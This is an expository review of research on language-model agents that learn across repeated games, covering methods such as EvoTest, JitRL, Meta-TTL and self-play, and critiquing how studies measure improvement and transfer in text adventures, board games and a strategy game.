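A reflection often mixes the rules of a game with advice on playing it well. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) has the agent keep these in separate texts, a rulebook and a strategic playbook. The rulebook starts empty, and at first the agent knows only which actions it can take.

Before each move, the model uses the rulebook to predict the result of every available action. It also uses the playbook to help judge how promising the current position is, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Every five games, it reviews the record of play and revises its notes.

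Wang and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three single-player puzzles from TextArena. In Minesweeper, on a 5 × 5 grid with three mines, the agent's success rate peaked at 54%, compared with 26% for the same model when it had the real rules but no experience. The agent reached 84% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole.

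The improvement cannot all be credited to the notes, because Wang and colleagues also trained the model's weights on the results of its games. Their better evidence comes from agents that trained on one game and then played another with their weights frozen. The agent trained on Frozen Lake reached 46.9% in Minesweeper, and its success rate rose as it revised its notes. Its weights did not change during the run, so they cannot explain that rise, but its earlier training may explain part of its 21-point lead over the untrained model, since practice on one grid puzzle could improve a model's reasoning about another.

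The published Minesweeper rulebook is detailed but contains a mistake. One line says that a winning board has no hidden cells, although the mines stay hidden when a player wins, and another line gives the condition correctly. The model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Minesweeper, so the model may have recalled the rules as much as worked them out.

### Rewriting the whole agent between games

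He and colleagues wanted a standard test of improvement over repeated games, which they call J-TTL, for Jericho Test-Time Learning. Jericho is a collection of text adventures such as *Zork*, in which a single player explores a fictional world by typing commands and earns points for progress. An agent plays the same adventure 50 times, with up to 110 commands per game, and the world returns to the same starting state each time. The score for a run of K games is

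AUC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K)) / (K × R_max)

where R(e) is the number of points in game e and R_max is the most that a player can earn. The fresh-start control is an agent that never changes.

EvoTest, the method that He and colleagues propose, revises four parts of the agent after each game:

- the prompt, which contains a plan and a list of actions to avoid
- a memory of moves that earned points and moves that led nowhere
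- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are
- small routines, such as a program that condenses the game so far into a list of milestones

A second model, called the Evolver, reads the full transcript and proposes new versions of the agent. The scaffold then has to choose between a new version and the one it just used. It picks the version with the highest value of

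average score so far + β√(ln N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of games played, n is the number of games with that version, and β sets how much the scaffold favours versions it has rarely tried. After 20 games, the second term is 1.73β for an untried version but only 0.55β for one that has played nine games. If a new version does badly, its average falls and the scaffold can return to the old one. Without this rule, the AUC in the adventure *Detective* fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

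EvoTest averaged 0.47 across six adventures with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, compared with 0.34 for the best competing method and 0.11 for an agent that never changed. Its lead over competing methods came mostly from *Detective* and *Library*, which only EvoTest won. In the other four, it was at most 0.05 ahead of the best alternative.

The Evolver was OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than the player, and He and colleagues did not include a rules-only control. But with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, as the Evolver, the AUC in *Detective* was still 0.68, compared with 0.21 for the unchanging agent. A stronger Evolver helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on one. o3 also does not seem to have recited a published solution to *Zork I*, since EvoTest scored only 0.14 on that game.

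The *Library* transcripts show how reading a whole game can reveal a lesson that can't be seen from the score alone. In its first game, the agent found the book it needed but got stuck at the security gates. By the twelfth, its prompt included an instruction to ask a technician about the gates. Asking earns no points, but the agent has to do it before it can solve a later puzzle.

### Changing the probability of each move

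Advice in a prompt only helps if the model follows it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (JitRL; Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adjusting the model's logits, the numbers that determine how likely it is to choose each move, without changing its weights. If move a has logit z(a), its probability is e^z(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidate moves.

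After each game, an evaluator model gives every move a score r. The scaffold then calculates the move's return, which also includes a share of the scores that followed:

Gₜ = rₜ + 0.5rₜ₊₁ + 0.25rₜ₊₂ + …

It stores the situation, the move and the return. When the agent later meets a similar situation, the scaffold retrieves up to ten of these records and calculates an advantage for each candidate move:

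A(a) = average return after move a − average return over all the retrieved records

The method divides each advantage by the largest absolute advantage, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. It then adds β × A(a) to the logit of each move a, where A(a) is the move's scaled advantage and β controls the strength of the adjustment. Li and colleagues prove that this is the best way to favour moves with high advantages while staying close to the model's original preferences, provided the advantages are right.

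One of the paper's examples comes from *Zork III*, where the player stands at the top of a cliff with a rope. At first, the model favors climbing down, which is fatal. It should tie the rope to a railing first. The paper gives the logits before and after learning but not the records the model learned from, so the returns below are invented to match the logits.

In the first game, the agent climbs down and dies. The evaluator scores the move −8, and because the game ends there, the return is also −8. The scaffold stores this with a description of the cliff.

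In the second game, the agent reaches the cliff again and the scaffold retrieves that one record. The average return and the return for climbing down are both −8, so climbing down has an advantage of zero and its logit stays the same. Untried moves get a default value higher than −8, so their logits go up. This makes the agent more likely to try one of them, but it hasn't yet learned which one works better.

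The agent ties the rope. The evaluator scores this move 2 and the safe descent 4, so tying the rope has a return of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, ignoring anything later. Some games later, the scaffold retrieves four records of climbing down without the rope and two of tying it. The average return over all six is −4. With β = 1.2, the logits change as follows.

| Move | Average return | Advantage | Scaled advantage | Old logit | New logit |
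|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb down | −8 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Tie rope to railing | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

If these were the only two options, the chance of tying the rope would rise from 38% to 79%. The retrieval step has to distinguish a player who is holding the rope from one who has already tied it. Otherwise, the four deaths would also discourage the safe descent.

JitRL did better than EvoTest in all three adventures that Li and colleagues tested, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player. The table shows average points per game over 50 games.

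| Method | *Library* | *Zork I* | *Zork III* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Reflexion | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

Using the records to change the logits also seems to work better than putting them in the prompt as advice. When Li and colleagues tried the prompt in a web-browsing test, the success rate fell by three to four percentage points on the two websites they tested.

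A weakness of the method is that it always scales the largest advantage to 1. In the cliff example, the new logits would be exactly the same if tying the rope had turned out only slightly better than climbing down. A small difference due to luck can therefore change the agent's play as much as the difference between surviving and dying.

Li and colleagues also point out that the method depends on matching situations by their text descriptions, which may work badly for chess. Two positions can have almost identical descriptions even though only one of them is lost.

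### Learning how to give advice

In the methods so far, a person decided how the agent should learn from a game, for example by writing the instructions for its reflections. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves those instructions by trial and error. Gemini 3 Flash plays an adventure six times. After each game, GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites the player's prompt, following a text called the meta-prompt.

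An outer loop improves the meta-prompt. A model reviews a complete run, looks for faults in how GPT-5 gave advice, and proposes a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it improves results across a set of validation tasks. The process took 12 to 15 rounds and cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. Lou and colleagues then froze the meta-prompt and used it in adventures that had not been used to develop it.

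The weighted average counts later games more heavily than earlier ones. Game 1 has a weight of 1, game 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In one run of the adventure *Balances*, the agent scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25 points, for a weighted average of 18.8. The same scores in reverse order would give 14.5, although the ordinary average is 16.7 either way.

On three new adventures, the agent earned a weighted average of 41% of the available points. The same two models earned 29% with a meta-prompt that Lou and colleagues had not optimised, and the player earned 23% without any learning. The difference between 29% and 41% is good evidence that the learned instructions helped, because only the meta-prompt differed.

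Much of the meta-prompt is advice a good human coach might give. It instructs GPT-5 to check whether the player followed the previous advice before deciding the advice was wrong, and to record the conditions under which a discovery held. It also recommends keeping a reliable sequence of moves and testing new ideas where a failure would do little harm.

In the *Balances* run, the player had to balance a pair of scales. GPT-5's first two ideas, adding a silver coin and casting a spell, failed. Since the player had followed the advice exactly, GPT-5 dropped the spell and reviewed the record. One side had been too light without the silver coin and too heavy with it, so GPT-5 suggested replacing the bronze coin with the silver one, which worked. The two failures did not lower the score because each plan began with the commands that had earned the first 15 points.

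Simple reflection did less well in the same experiments. On the three adventures that Lou and colleagues used to develop the meta-prompt, Reflexion earned 17% of the points, compared with 20% for an agent that did not learn. In J-TTL, Reflexion had nearly tripled the score of the non-learning agent. J-TTL used an older model and much longer runs, of 50 games rather than six, so the benefit of Reflexion may depend on the model and the number of games.

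### What an opponent adds

Jericho games are single-player, so these results say little about competitive play. The world starts in the same state every time, so a list of commands that earned 15 points in one game will usually earn them again in the next. He et al. acknowledge that EvoTest's strategies overfit to a particular adventure and could fail if, for example, a key were in a different room. These agents have a learning gain by the definition used earlier, but much of what they learn is a walkthrough of a particular adventure.

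A walkthrough stops working once an opponent departs from it, so an agent needs lessons that apply to positions it has never seen, such as the value of keeping many moves available in Othello.

An opponent also makes it harder to tell good moves from bad ones. In *Zork III*, climbing down without the rope is always a mistake, but in poker a good call often loses. If one move wins 55% of the time and another 45%, and the agent has tried each five times, the worse move will have the better record about a quarter of the time. JitRL could then give the worse move the full boost, because the scaling ignores how small the difference is. EvoTest would have a similar problem when choosing between versions of an agent, since reliably telling similar win rates apart takes hundreds of games.

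Stored records can mislead an agent when its opponent is also learning. A bluff that works in the first ten games may fail in the next ten because the opponent has noticed it, but the records will still favor it. Li and colleagues prove that JitRL's estimates become accurate as its memory grows, but they assume that a move's value depends only on the situation and the agent's own way of playing, which isn't true when the opponent adapts.

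Guo and colleagues tested agents of this kind on board games and found that the gains were often noisy and short-lived.

### Training on self-play

In self-play, two copies of a model play each other, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The updated model then plays a copy of itself, and the cycle repeats. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models this way on zero-sum games from TextArena, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It argues that this training encourages models to reason.

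The opponent's strength matters because many training algorithms learn from differences between results. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model play a group of games from the same starting point and gives each game an advantage of

(result − average result of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model plays a group of eight games, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and is trained on each score's difference from the group average, divided by the standard deviation. If it wins two games, each win gets +1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it wins or loses all eight, the differences are zero and it learns nothing. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to train a version of their agent that chose moves without reasoning first, because it either always solved a given puzzle or always failed. A group is much more likely to contain both wins and losses when the opponent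 is equally strong.

Training on games can make a model play better, but it tends to need many more games than methods that leave the weights unchanged. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO averaged only 16.2 points in *Zork I*. Better settings raised its average to 40.7, close to the 42.1 that JitRL achieved with the same model, but this took 3,200 games, compared with 50 for JitRL.

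Even very successful self-play does not show that the finished model adapts during use. Suppose training raises a model's win rate against some opponent from 40% to 70%, and developers then freeze the weights and release the model. Without a memory, it will win about 70% of both its first hundred games against that opponent and its next hundred. If it also wins 70% with records of its earlier games in the prompt, training has improved its play equally with and without experience, and its learning gain is zero.

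Ordinary self-play does little to train a model to learn during use, because it rewards each game separately. If a model loses a game to find out how an opponent responds to a bluff, that game counts only as a loss, even if it helps the model win the next five. Developers can encourage adaptation by rewarding results over a whole run of games and keeping the earlier games in the prompt. Lin and colleagues take this approach in their cross-episode training.

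The fresh-start control can test whether such training works, provided the weights are frozen and the model did not train on the games. In a related test, Lou and colleagues trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better advice between games. On new adventures, the player's weighted score with this advice was 17.4% of the available points, barely more than the 16.8% it achieved with advice from the untrained model. Improving the small model's instructions instead of its weights raised the score to 23.2%, with less than a fifth as many practice runs. The test covered only one small model and three adventures, so it is weak evidence against training for adaptation in general.

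## Does the way an agent plays change, or only its results?

A win rate records only the result of each game, so it may not show improvement in an agent that keeps losing. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had three large models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, each play ten games of Connect Four against a conventional search program. All three lost every game, but Gemini lasted 13.9 moves on average and GLM only 6.2. An agent that improved from GLM's level to Gemini's through practice would still have a win rate of zero.

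An agent can also get good results while making bad moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small model trained on a simple board game drew all 16 of its games against one commercial model. Yet only 77% of its moves across all completed games were optimal, and it lost 84 games to stronger models. It may have drawn the 16 games partly because its opponent did not exploit its mistakes.

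### Scoring each move

To see such differences, researchers use a program that evaluates every legal move in a position. The simplest measure is how often the player picks the move the program rates highest. This is coarse because a chess position often has several moves of similar quality, as *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) points out. A finer measure is regret, the value of the best move minus the value of the move played.

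Chess programs usually express values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. But losing 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position and change nothing in a position that is already won, as *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains. Researchers therefore often convert a value of c centipawns into a chance of winning, using a formula from the chess website Lichess:

win probability = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

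Going from level to 100 centipawns behind lowers this from 50% to 41%, while going from 1,000 ahead to 900 ahead lowers it by only one percentage point.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses centipawns rather than win probability, because win probability barely distinguishes good moves from bad ones once a game is decided. Weak agents spend much of each game in lost positions, where their play could improve a lot with hardly any effect on their estimated chance of winning.

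Another option is to sort errors by size. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports how often models make inaccuracies, mistakes and blunders. These rates could show whether an agent has stopped making its worst errors or only makes fewer small ones.

Illegal moves still need a separate count. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts chosen for their success on chess puzzles slightly lowered the average regret of three models in full games, but two of the three attempted illegal moves more often.

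### Three games with a tempting bad move

Guo and colleagues applied this approach to learning across games. They chose three games in which a beginner is likely to favour a short-sighted move, which they call the greedy move.

| Game | Greedy move | How the program evaluates moves |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row (Connect Four) | Extend a line or block the opponent's | A solver works out the result of perfect play |
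| Othello on a 6 × 6 board | Flip the most discs | A search looks five moves ahead |
| CircleCat | Put a wall on the free cell nearest the cat | A formula scores how much the wall hinders escape |

In CircleCat, the player adds one wall per turn, and then the cat moves one step. The player wins by trapping the cat and loses if it reaches the edge of the board. A wall earns 3 points for each step it adds to the cat's shortest escape route, 1.5 for each edge cell it puts out of reach, and 0.05 for each cell it removes from the area the cat can reach. Cutting off every exit earns another 20 points.

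Some of the three programs are more authoritative than others. The Four in a Row solver is exact, but the Othello search stops after five moves and then estimates who is ahead. The researchers chose the weights in CircleCat, and different weights could favour a different wall.

### Two measures of short-sighted play

To compare games with different scoring scales, Guo and colleagues convert the value V(a) of each legal move into a share between 0 and 1:

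P(a) = e^(V(a)/T) / Σ e^(V(b)/T)

The sum covers all legal moves b, so the shares add up to 1. T is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature gives the best move a share close to 1, and a high temperature makes the shares more even.

The first measure, greedy value difference (GVD), is the average advantage over the greedy move:

GVD = average of [P(move played) − P(greedy move)]

The other, greedy trap avoidance (GTA), uses only traps, which are positions where the best move beats the greedy move by at least a set margin:

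GTA = traps in which the player chose a better move than the greedy one / all traps

This example uses an invented Othello position with three legal moves. The temperature is 10, and the margin for a trap is 5 points, as in the study.

| Move | Discs flipped | Value | P | Advantage over greedy move | Avoids the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −10 | 0.09 | 0 | No |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 | Yes |
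| C | 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Yes |

Move A is greedy, and it is a trap because C is worth 20 points more. Suppose a player meets four positions with these values and plays A, B, C and C. Its GVD is (0 + 0.15 + 0.58 + 0.58) / 4, or about 0.33, and its GTA is 75%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the player then switches to B every time, its GTA rises to 100% while its GVD falls to 0.15. A player choosing at random would average a GTA of 67% and a GVD of 0.24. High trap avoidance is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it clearly exceeds the random average.

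GVD also depends heavily on the temperature, which the paper does not report. At a temperature of 1, B's advantage in this example would fall from 0.15 to less than 0.0001, so an agent that learned to play B instead of A would seem to have learned nothing.

In Four in a Row, the margin for a trap is one point. The solver's values reflect how soon a player can force a win, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). A "trap" might therefore be a move that still wins but takes slightly longer.

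### How people's play changed

Guo and colleagues collected 709 games from 32 master's and doctoral students who reported no recent experience with the games. Each student completed at least 11 games. The researchers compared each student's first three games with their last three, using measures specific to each game.

| Game | People | What improved | Number who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 12 | Choosing the solver's best column | 12 |
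| | | Finding the best column in critical positions | 11 |
| | | Playing in central columns early on | 12 |
| Othello | 11 | Finding the best move in critical positions | 10 |
| | | Having more legal moves than the opponent | 7 |
| CircleCat | 9 | Lengthening the cat's escape route | 9 |
| | | Cutting off exits | 9 |
| | | Shrinking the area the cat can reach | 8 |

Most of these results are hard to attribute to luck. If each person were equally likely to get better or worse, all 12 would improve only once in 4,096 tries. The exception is the increase in legal moves in Othello, because luck alone would produce at least seven improvements out of 11 about 27% of the time.

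The median person also moved away from greedy play within the first ten games, though less smoothly in CircleCat. But the median win rate rose only from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, and stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat.

The win-rate comparison may not have been a fair test, however. It seems to compare each person's first ten games with their last ten, and someone who played only 11 games would have nine of them in both groups.

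The selection of participants may also have made learning look more reliable than it is. Guo and colleagues removed incomplete and invalid sessions, which left 12, 11 and 9 people in the three games. These add up to the 32 recruited, so everyone may have been kept, or some people may have played more than one game while others dropped out. If those who dropped out were the ones who weren't improving, the rest would look like better learners than people in general.

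### How the agents' play changed

The study tested four agents that revise their own notes or instructions: EvoTest, ReasoningBank, the rulebook-and-playbook agent from *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (CEL), and EvolveR. Each played 128 episodes of each game.

The agents sometimes played better for a while, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared in later episodes. This was true of both greedy-move measures and of the measures specific to each game. Win rates were too low to show these changes. In the first ten and last ten games that the researchers compared, the four agents won two games out of 240. EvolveR won both, among its first ten games.

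Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents sometimes discover better moves but do not turn them into lasting habits. The results support this for the agents and games tested, but some of the instability may be sampling noise. If an agent makes 12 moves per game and half of them match the solver's choice, the standard error of that share is about eight percentage points over three games, and about 12 for the change between two three-game stages. An agent whose skill never changed could easily appear to gain ten points and then lose them.

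The graphs also compare each agent's results with the median of about ten people. A median smooths out ups and downs, so a single agent would look less steady than the human median even if it learned as well as a typical person. The number of people who improved is better evidence of a real difference because it does not rely on the smoothed curve.

The number of episodes is also inconsistent. The text gives 128, but the graphs and win rates stop at episode 75, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other 53.

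### Four places where learning can fail

Guo and colleagues also read records of the agents' games, mostly from around episode 50, and sorted the failures into four levels. Each level depends on the ones before it.

An agent has to know what the board will look like after its move. In its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, CEL wrote that a piece in column 4 would complete a vertical line and win. It did not, and CEL later lost the game. CEL had already written a very long strategy text, but advice about checking for wins can't help an agent that gets the resulting board wrong.

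An agent also has to judge which of its possible moves leads to the best position. Late in an Othello game, ReasoningBank had two legal moves and wrote that it needed to work through the consequences of each. It later had to pass twice and lost 12–24. It seems to have failed to compare the moves, but the paper doesn't show that the other move would have avoided the passes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of this problem in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They studied a relative of Connect Four in which players can place pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board. They used GPT-5 to turn models' written reasoning into trees of possible moves and replies. On average, the deepest line a model considered was less than two moves long, counting both players' moves. Earlier research on people playing the same game estimated four to six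 moves, though by a different method.

The models did not seem to use even the deeper lines they wrote. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers restored only the discussion of that move and its immediate consequences, the choice differed from the original in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper analysis lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

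A good principle helps only if it affects the agent's moves. Before CEL's fiftieth game of CircleCat, its strategy text already recommended sealing exits shared by several escape routes. But during the game, CEL placed a wall at the top edge only when the cat was one step away, and the cat escaped through another cell.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap with Gemma 2, a model that is now old. The model repeatedly chose among buttons with unknown average payouts. It had to score each button by balancing past rewards against the value of trying something new, then press the button with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

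In the newer *Learn2Play Bench*, Li and colleagues describe an agent running a haunted inn. The agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

A lesson from one game also has to improve play in the next. After losing 12–24, ReasoningBank lost its next game 11–25 and had to pass at the same two points in the game. Guo and colleagues suggest that its reflections mentioned running out of moves but not the earlier decisions that caused it. CEL's CircleCat strategy grew by about 11% after the cat escaped, but the cat escaped through the same cell in the next game.

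Keeping a record of a mistake can make an agent more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight small models with up to 1.7 billion weights on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On the whole, showing the models a record of an illegal move and its error message made them more likely to choose that move again. Records of legal moves that lost did not have this effect. Describing the failure without writing out the move avoided the problem. Much larger models may not behave this way, but the result is a reason to test different wordings for a scaffold's records of failure.

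The four levels are a useful list of things to check, but the study does not show how common each failure is, and it uses the same CircleCat games as examples of more than one level. An experiment could separate the levels by removing one difficulty at a time. For example, the scaffold could first show the agent the exact board that each legal move would produce. A sharp improvement in play would indicate that simulation had been a major problem. Otherwise, the scaffold could add the program's evaluation of each board.

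### What the comparison leaves open

The paper does not name the model behind the four agents, so its main result is hard to generalise. A weak model might fail to use notes that would help a strong one. Li and colleagues tested two of the same designs with named models on the single-player games of *Learn2Play Bench*. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest averaged 14.7 points more than the fresh-start control, and ReasoningBank averaged 8.7 more. With Kimi K3, the gains were 16.1 and 8.2 points, so both designs can help a capable model in some games.

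Guo and colleagues did not include a fresh-start control, so it is unclear whether the notes helped or harmed the agents' play.

Three games are also a narrow sample, and the researchers chose them partly because the greedy move is often bad. They left out chess and Go as too difficult to learn in a few games, and 2048 because a single game can take hundreds of moves. An agent that keeps making bad greedy moves could still learn other things, such as when to bluff.

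Guo and colleagues tried several other Othello measures, including the severity of blunders, and left them out of the main results. They may have had good reasons, but choosing measures after seeing the data makes it easier to find a pattern that is due to chance.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took 10,000 poker hands involving the program Pluribus and adjusted the function that estimated the value of each situation. Depending on the adjustment, the same hands gave overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. They recommend choosing the function before looking at the data and not changing it afterward.

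### When the program's best move is the wrong standard

A solver assumes that the opponent will reply perfectly, which may not be the best assumption against a weak player. Suppose one move wins by force, but the agent must then find eight exact follow-up moves and loses if it misses any. With a 90% chance of finding each, it will win 43% of the time. Another move allows a draw, but the opponent finds the drawing reply only 30% of the time and otherwise loses. That move gives an average score of 85%, counting a draw as half a win, yet the solver would classify it as a mistake, so an agent that learned to play it would seem to be getting worse.

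This problem is probably small in the study by Guo and colleagues, because most people and agents lost to the computer opponents and so had few chances to exploit weak replies. The study does not say how strong those opponents were. But strong opponents make the win rate even less informative. Plomecka and colleagues note that the first player can always force a win in Four in a Row on the standard board, so an agent that moved second against a perfect opponent would lose every game, however much it learned.

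If the opponent is weaker, researchers could evaluate a move by playing many games against it from the resulting position. This would be slow, but it would measure how well the move works in practice. They would also have to decide who plays the agent's remaining moves, since a strong program might win from positions that the agent would lose.

In games of chance, researchers can instead correct the results for luck. If a card improves a player's prospects by two chips more than the average card would, they subtract two chips from that player's result. *AIVAT* (2016) combines such corrections for cards and for players' choices. In poker, it reached the same statistical certainty with a tenth of the data. The corrected average still estimates the player's real winnings even if the method for estimating players' prospects is inaccurate, as long as it was fixed in advance.

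The full method requires at least one player's probability of choosing each action, which researchers often do not know for a commercial language model. They can still correct for the cards alone, but this helps less. Kim and Sandholm cite an earlier reduction of about 23% in the standard deviation for two-player no-limit poker, which would cut the number of hands needed by roughly 40%. This correction does not apply to Othello, which has no cards.

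### Testing with the memory frozen

Rada and Lisý made lasting changes easier to detect by testing their agent separately from practice. The agent, REAPER, ran on GPT-5 nano and played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. In each of ten runs, it played five rounds, each with 20 practice games followed by 50 test games. Its memory could not change during the test games, so a lucky streak in practice could not be mistaken for a lasting improvement.

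After each practice game, the model judged separately whether each move was sound when played and whether it helped or hurt the result. A sound move in a lost game could therefore stay in memory as a good example. After each round, the model condensed these judgements into about 20 general rules.

| Memory | Optimal moves | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Past moves labelled only with the game's result | Not given | 81.8% |
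| Past moves with individual judgements | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| Individual judgements and general rules | 97.0% | 86.8% |

A draw is the best possible result against this opponent. When the model also turned its judgements of individual moves into rules, the share of bad moves fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. An improvement that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The judgements alone seem to have added little. These figures compare different kinds of memory, so they do not show how much the agent gained over having no memory.

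The share of optimal moves detected the improvement only slightly better than the draw rate did. This makes sense because a single mistake in tic-tac-toe loses the game against a perfect opponent, so both measures mostly count the same errors. But in Othello, an agent could cut its mistakes from ten per game to five and still lose every time, and only a move-by-move measure would detect the change.

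## Do lessons learned against one opponent work against another?

Rada and Lisý tested their tic-tac-toe agent against the same perfect opponent it had practised against. In ordinary use, an agent meets opponents it has never played, and a lesson that works against one may fail against the next. Transfer means that a gain persists with opponents, maps or games the agent did not meet while learning. The most detailed test of transfer comes from TextCraft, in which weak models practised against simple scripts and then faced much stronger language models.

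### A game with no single best army

TextCraft runs in steps called ticks. At every tick, both players read a description of what their side can see and send orders simultaneously, so neither can wait for the other's move. A player must scout to find enemy units outside its view. A tournament game still undecided after 250 ticks is a draw.

Workers bring in resources, but every worker delays the army. The three basic fighting units beat one another in a cycle.

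| Unit | Cost | Range | Extra damage against | Reduced damage against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 50 | 2 | Strikers (+30%) | Marauders (−40%) |
| Marauder | 60 | 4 | Soldiers (+40%) | Strikers (−20%) |
| Striker | 40 | 1 | Marauders (+20%) | Soldiers (−30%) |

The right army therefore depends on the opponent's army, which makes the game a demanding test of transfer.

Artiles and colleagues ranked 18 models in a tournament of 900 games. In each of ten rounds, every model played ten games against a model with a similar record, two on each of five maps, one from each side. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, Claude Fable 5.1 won 82, Claude Opus 5 won 76, Claude Sonnet 5 won 51, GPT-5.6 Sol won 49, GPT-5.6 Luna won 41 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4. Sol ranked above Sonnet despite winning fewer games because it faced stronger opponents, which the Bradley–Terry ratings adjust for.

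In the reading quiz, Haiku correctly answered all 106 factual questions and 88 of the 94 that needed a step of reasoning, such as which unit could attack a certain enemy without moving, so misreading the game does not explain why it came last. Opus missed two questions but won 76 games, more than the 45 won by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered every question correctly.

But the quiz did not test whether models could write valid orders. When the researchers grouped games by how they unfolded, 92 of Haiku's 100 games fell into a group where orders often failed and the army came late. Haiku also had to learn to give orders the game would accept.

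The scratchpad helped only three models and hurt results overall. In 180 games between copies of the same model, the side with the scratchpad won 61 and lost 114.

### From practice games to a handbook

In the learning experiment, two students, Haiku and Luna, each played against four scripts (Random, Economy, Rush and Defensive) on a single map. A generation was four games, one against each script. After each generation, the teacher, Sol, read all of the student's games so far and wrote a handbook of advice, which the student had in its prompt for the next four games.

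After 12 generations, or 48 games, Artiles and colleagues froze the handbooks from generations 3, 6, 9 and 12. The student used each one in 20 games against Sonnet, 20 against Sol and 20 against Opus. These opponents used high reasoning effort and had no handbooks. The teacher never saw the test games.

Sol wrote every handbook from scratch because revising the old one had worked less well in a trial with Haiku. Without a handbook, Haiku won two of 20 games against the older Sonnet 4.6. At the four checkpoints, it won 14, 11, 10 and 14 with a handbook that the teacher kept revising, and 15, 17, 17 and 18 with handbooks written from scratch. After the first session, 89% of the revising teacher's file reads were of the latest games, so it may have overreacted to them. However, each method ran only once, and the teacher that wrote from scratch also had a larger tool-use budget.

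### Gains against models never met in practice

Both students improved greatly against Sonnet and Sol. The table shows their win rates with the later handbooks. Haiku's results without a handbook come from the tournament.

| Student | Opponent | Without a handbook | With a late handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Sonnet 5 | 0% | 35% (generation 9), 55% (generation 12) |
| Haiku | Sol | 0% | 45–55% (generations 9 and 12) |
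| Luna | Sonnet 5 | 15% | 55–75% (generations 9 and 12) |
| Luna | Sol | 0% | 60% (generation 12) |

These are clear cases of transfer because the students had practised only against scripts. The last-placed model in the tournament roughly matched Sol, which had written its handbook.

The handbooks almost completely failed against Opus. In 80 games each, Haiku never won and Luna won twice.

Haiku's results also depended on how much its opponent reasoned. With its final handbook, Haiku won 19 of 20 games against Sonnet with reasoning switched off, but 11 of 20 against Sonnet with high reasoning. With the generation 6 handbook, it won 18 games against the non-reasoning version and four against the high-reasoning one. Testing against only the non-reasoning version would have greatly overstated how widely the lessons applied.

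### Was it the games or the advice?

For the rules-only control, Artiles and colleagues had Sol write a handbook without seeing any games. Haiku used this handbook in ten games against Sonnet and won none.

The researchers compared this with seven handbooks based on games: the original, three that new teacher sessions wrote from the same 48 games, and three from new runs with GPT-6 Astra as the teacher. Haiku won three to seven of its ten games with each handbook, or 35 of 70 in total. They calculate that luck would produce a gap this large only 0.4% of the time.

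That calculation treats all 80 games as independent, although games with the same handbook share its strengths and faults. Only one handbook was written from the rules alone. Even if such handbooks were as good on average as the others, a single one would come last of eight about one time in eight. The evidence that experience helps is therefore weaker than the 0.4% figure implies, and testing several more rules-only handbooks would make it much stronger.

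Small samples also explain why the original handbook won 11 of 20 games against Sonnet in the main test but only 3 of 10 in this one.

The two kinds of handbook also differed in style. All seven based on games set out one plan: six to eight workers, a barracks at around tick 20, and an army of marauders. The rules-only handbook covered every part of the game and gave broader, more qualified advice, recommending a mixed army and expansion "only when rich and secure". Artiles and colleagues suggest that weak models do better with a specific plan than with broad advice they have to interpret.

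If so, a specific plan written from the rules might have worked too. Researchers could test this by asking the teacher to write one specific build order before seeing any games. Similarly, the style of the strategies in Twenty Questions hurt the models' play regardless of where the advice came from.

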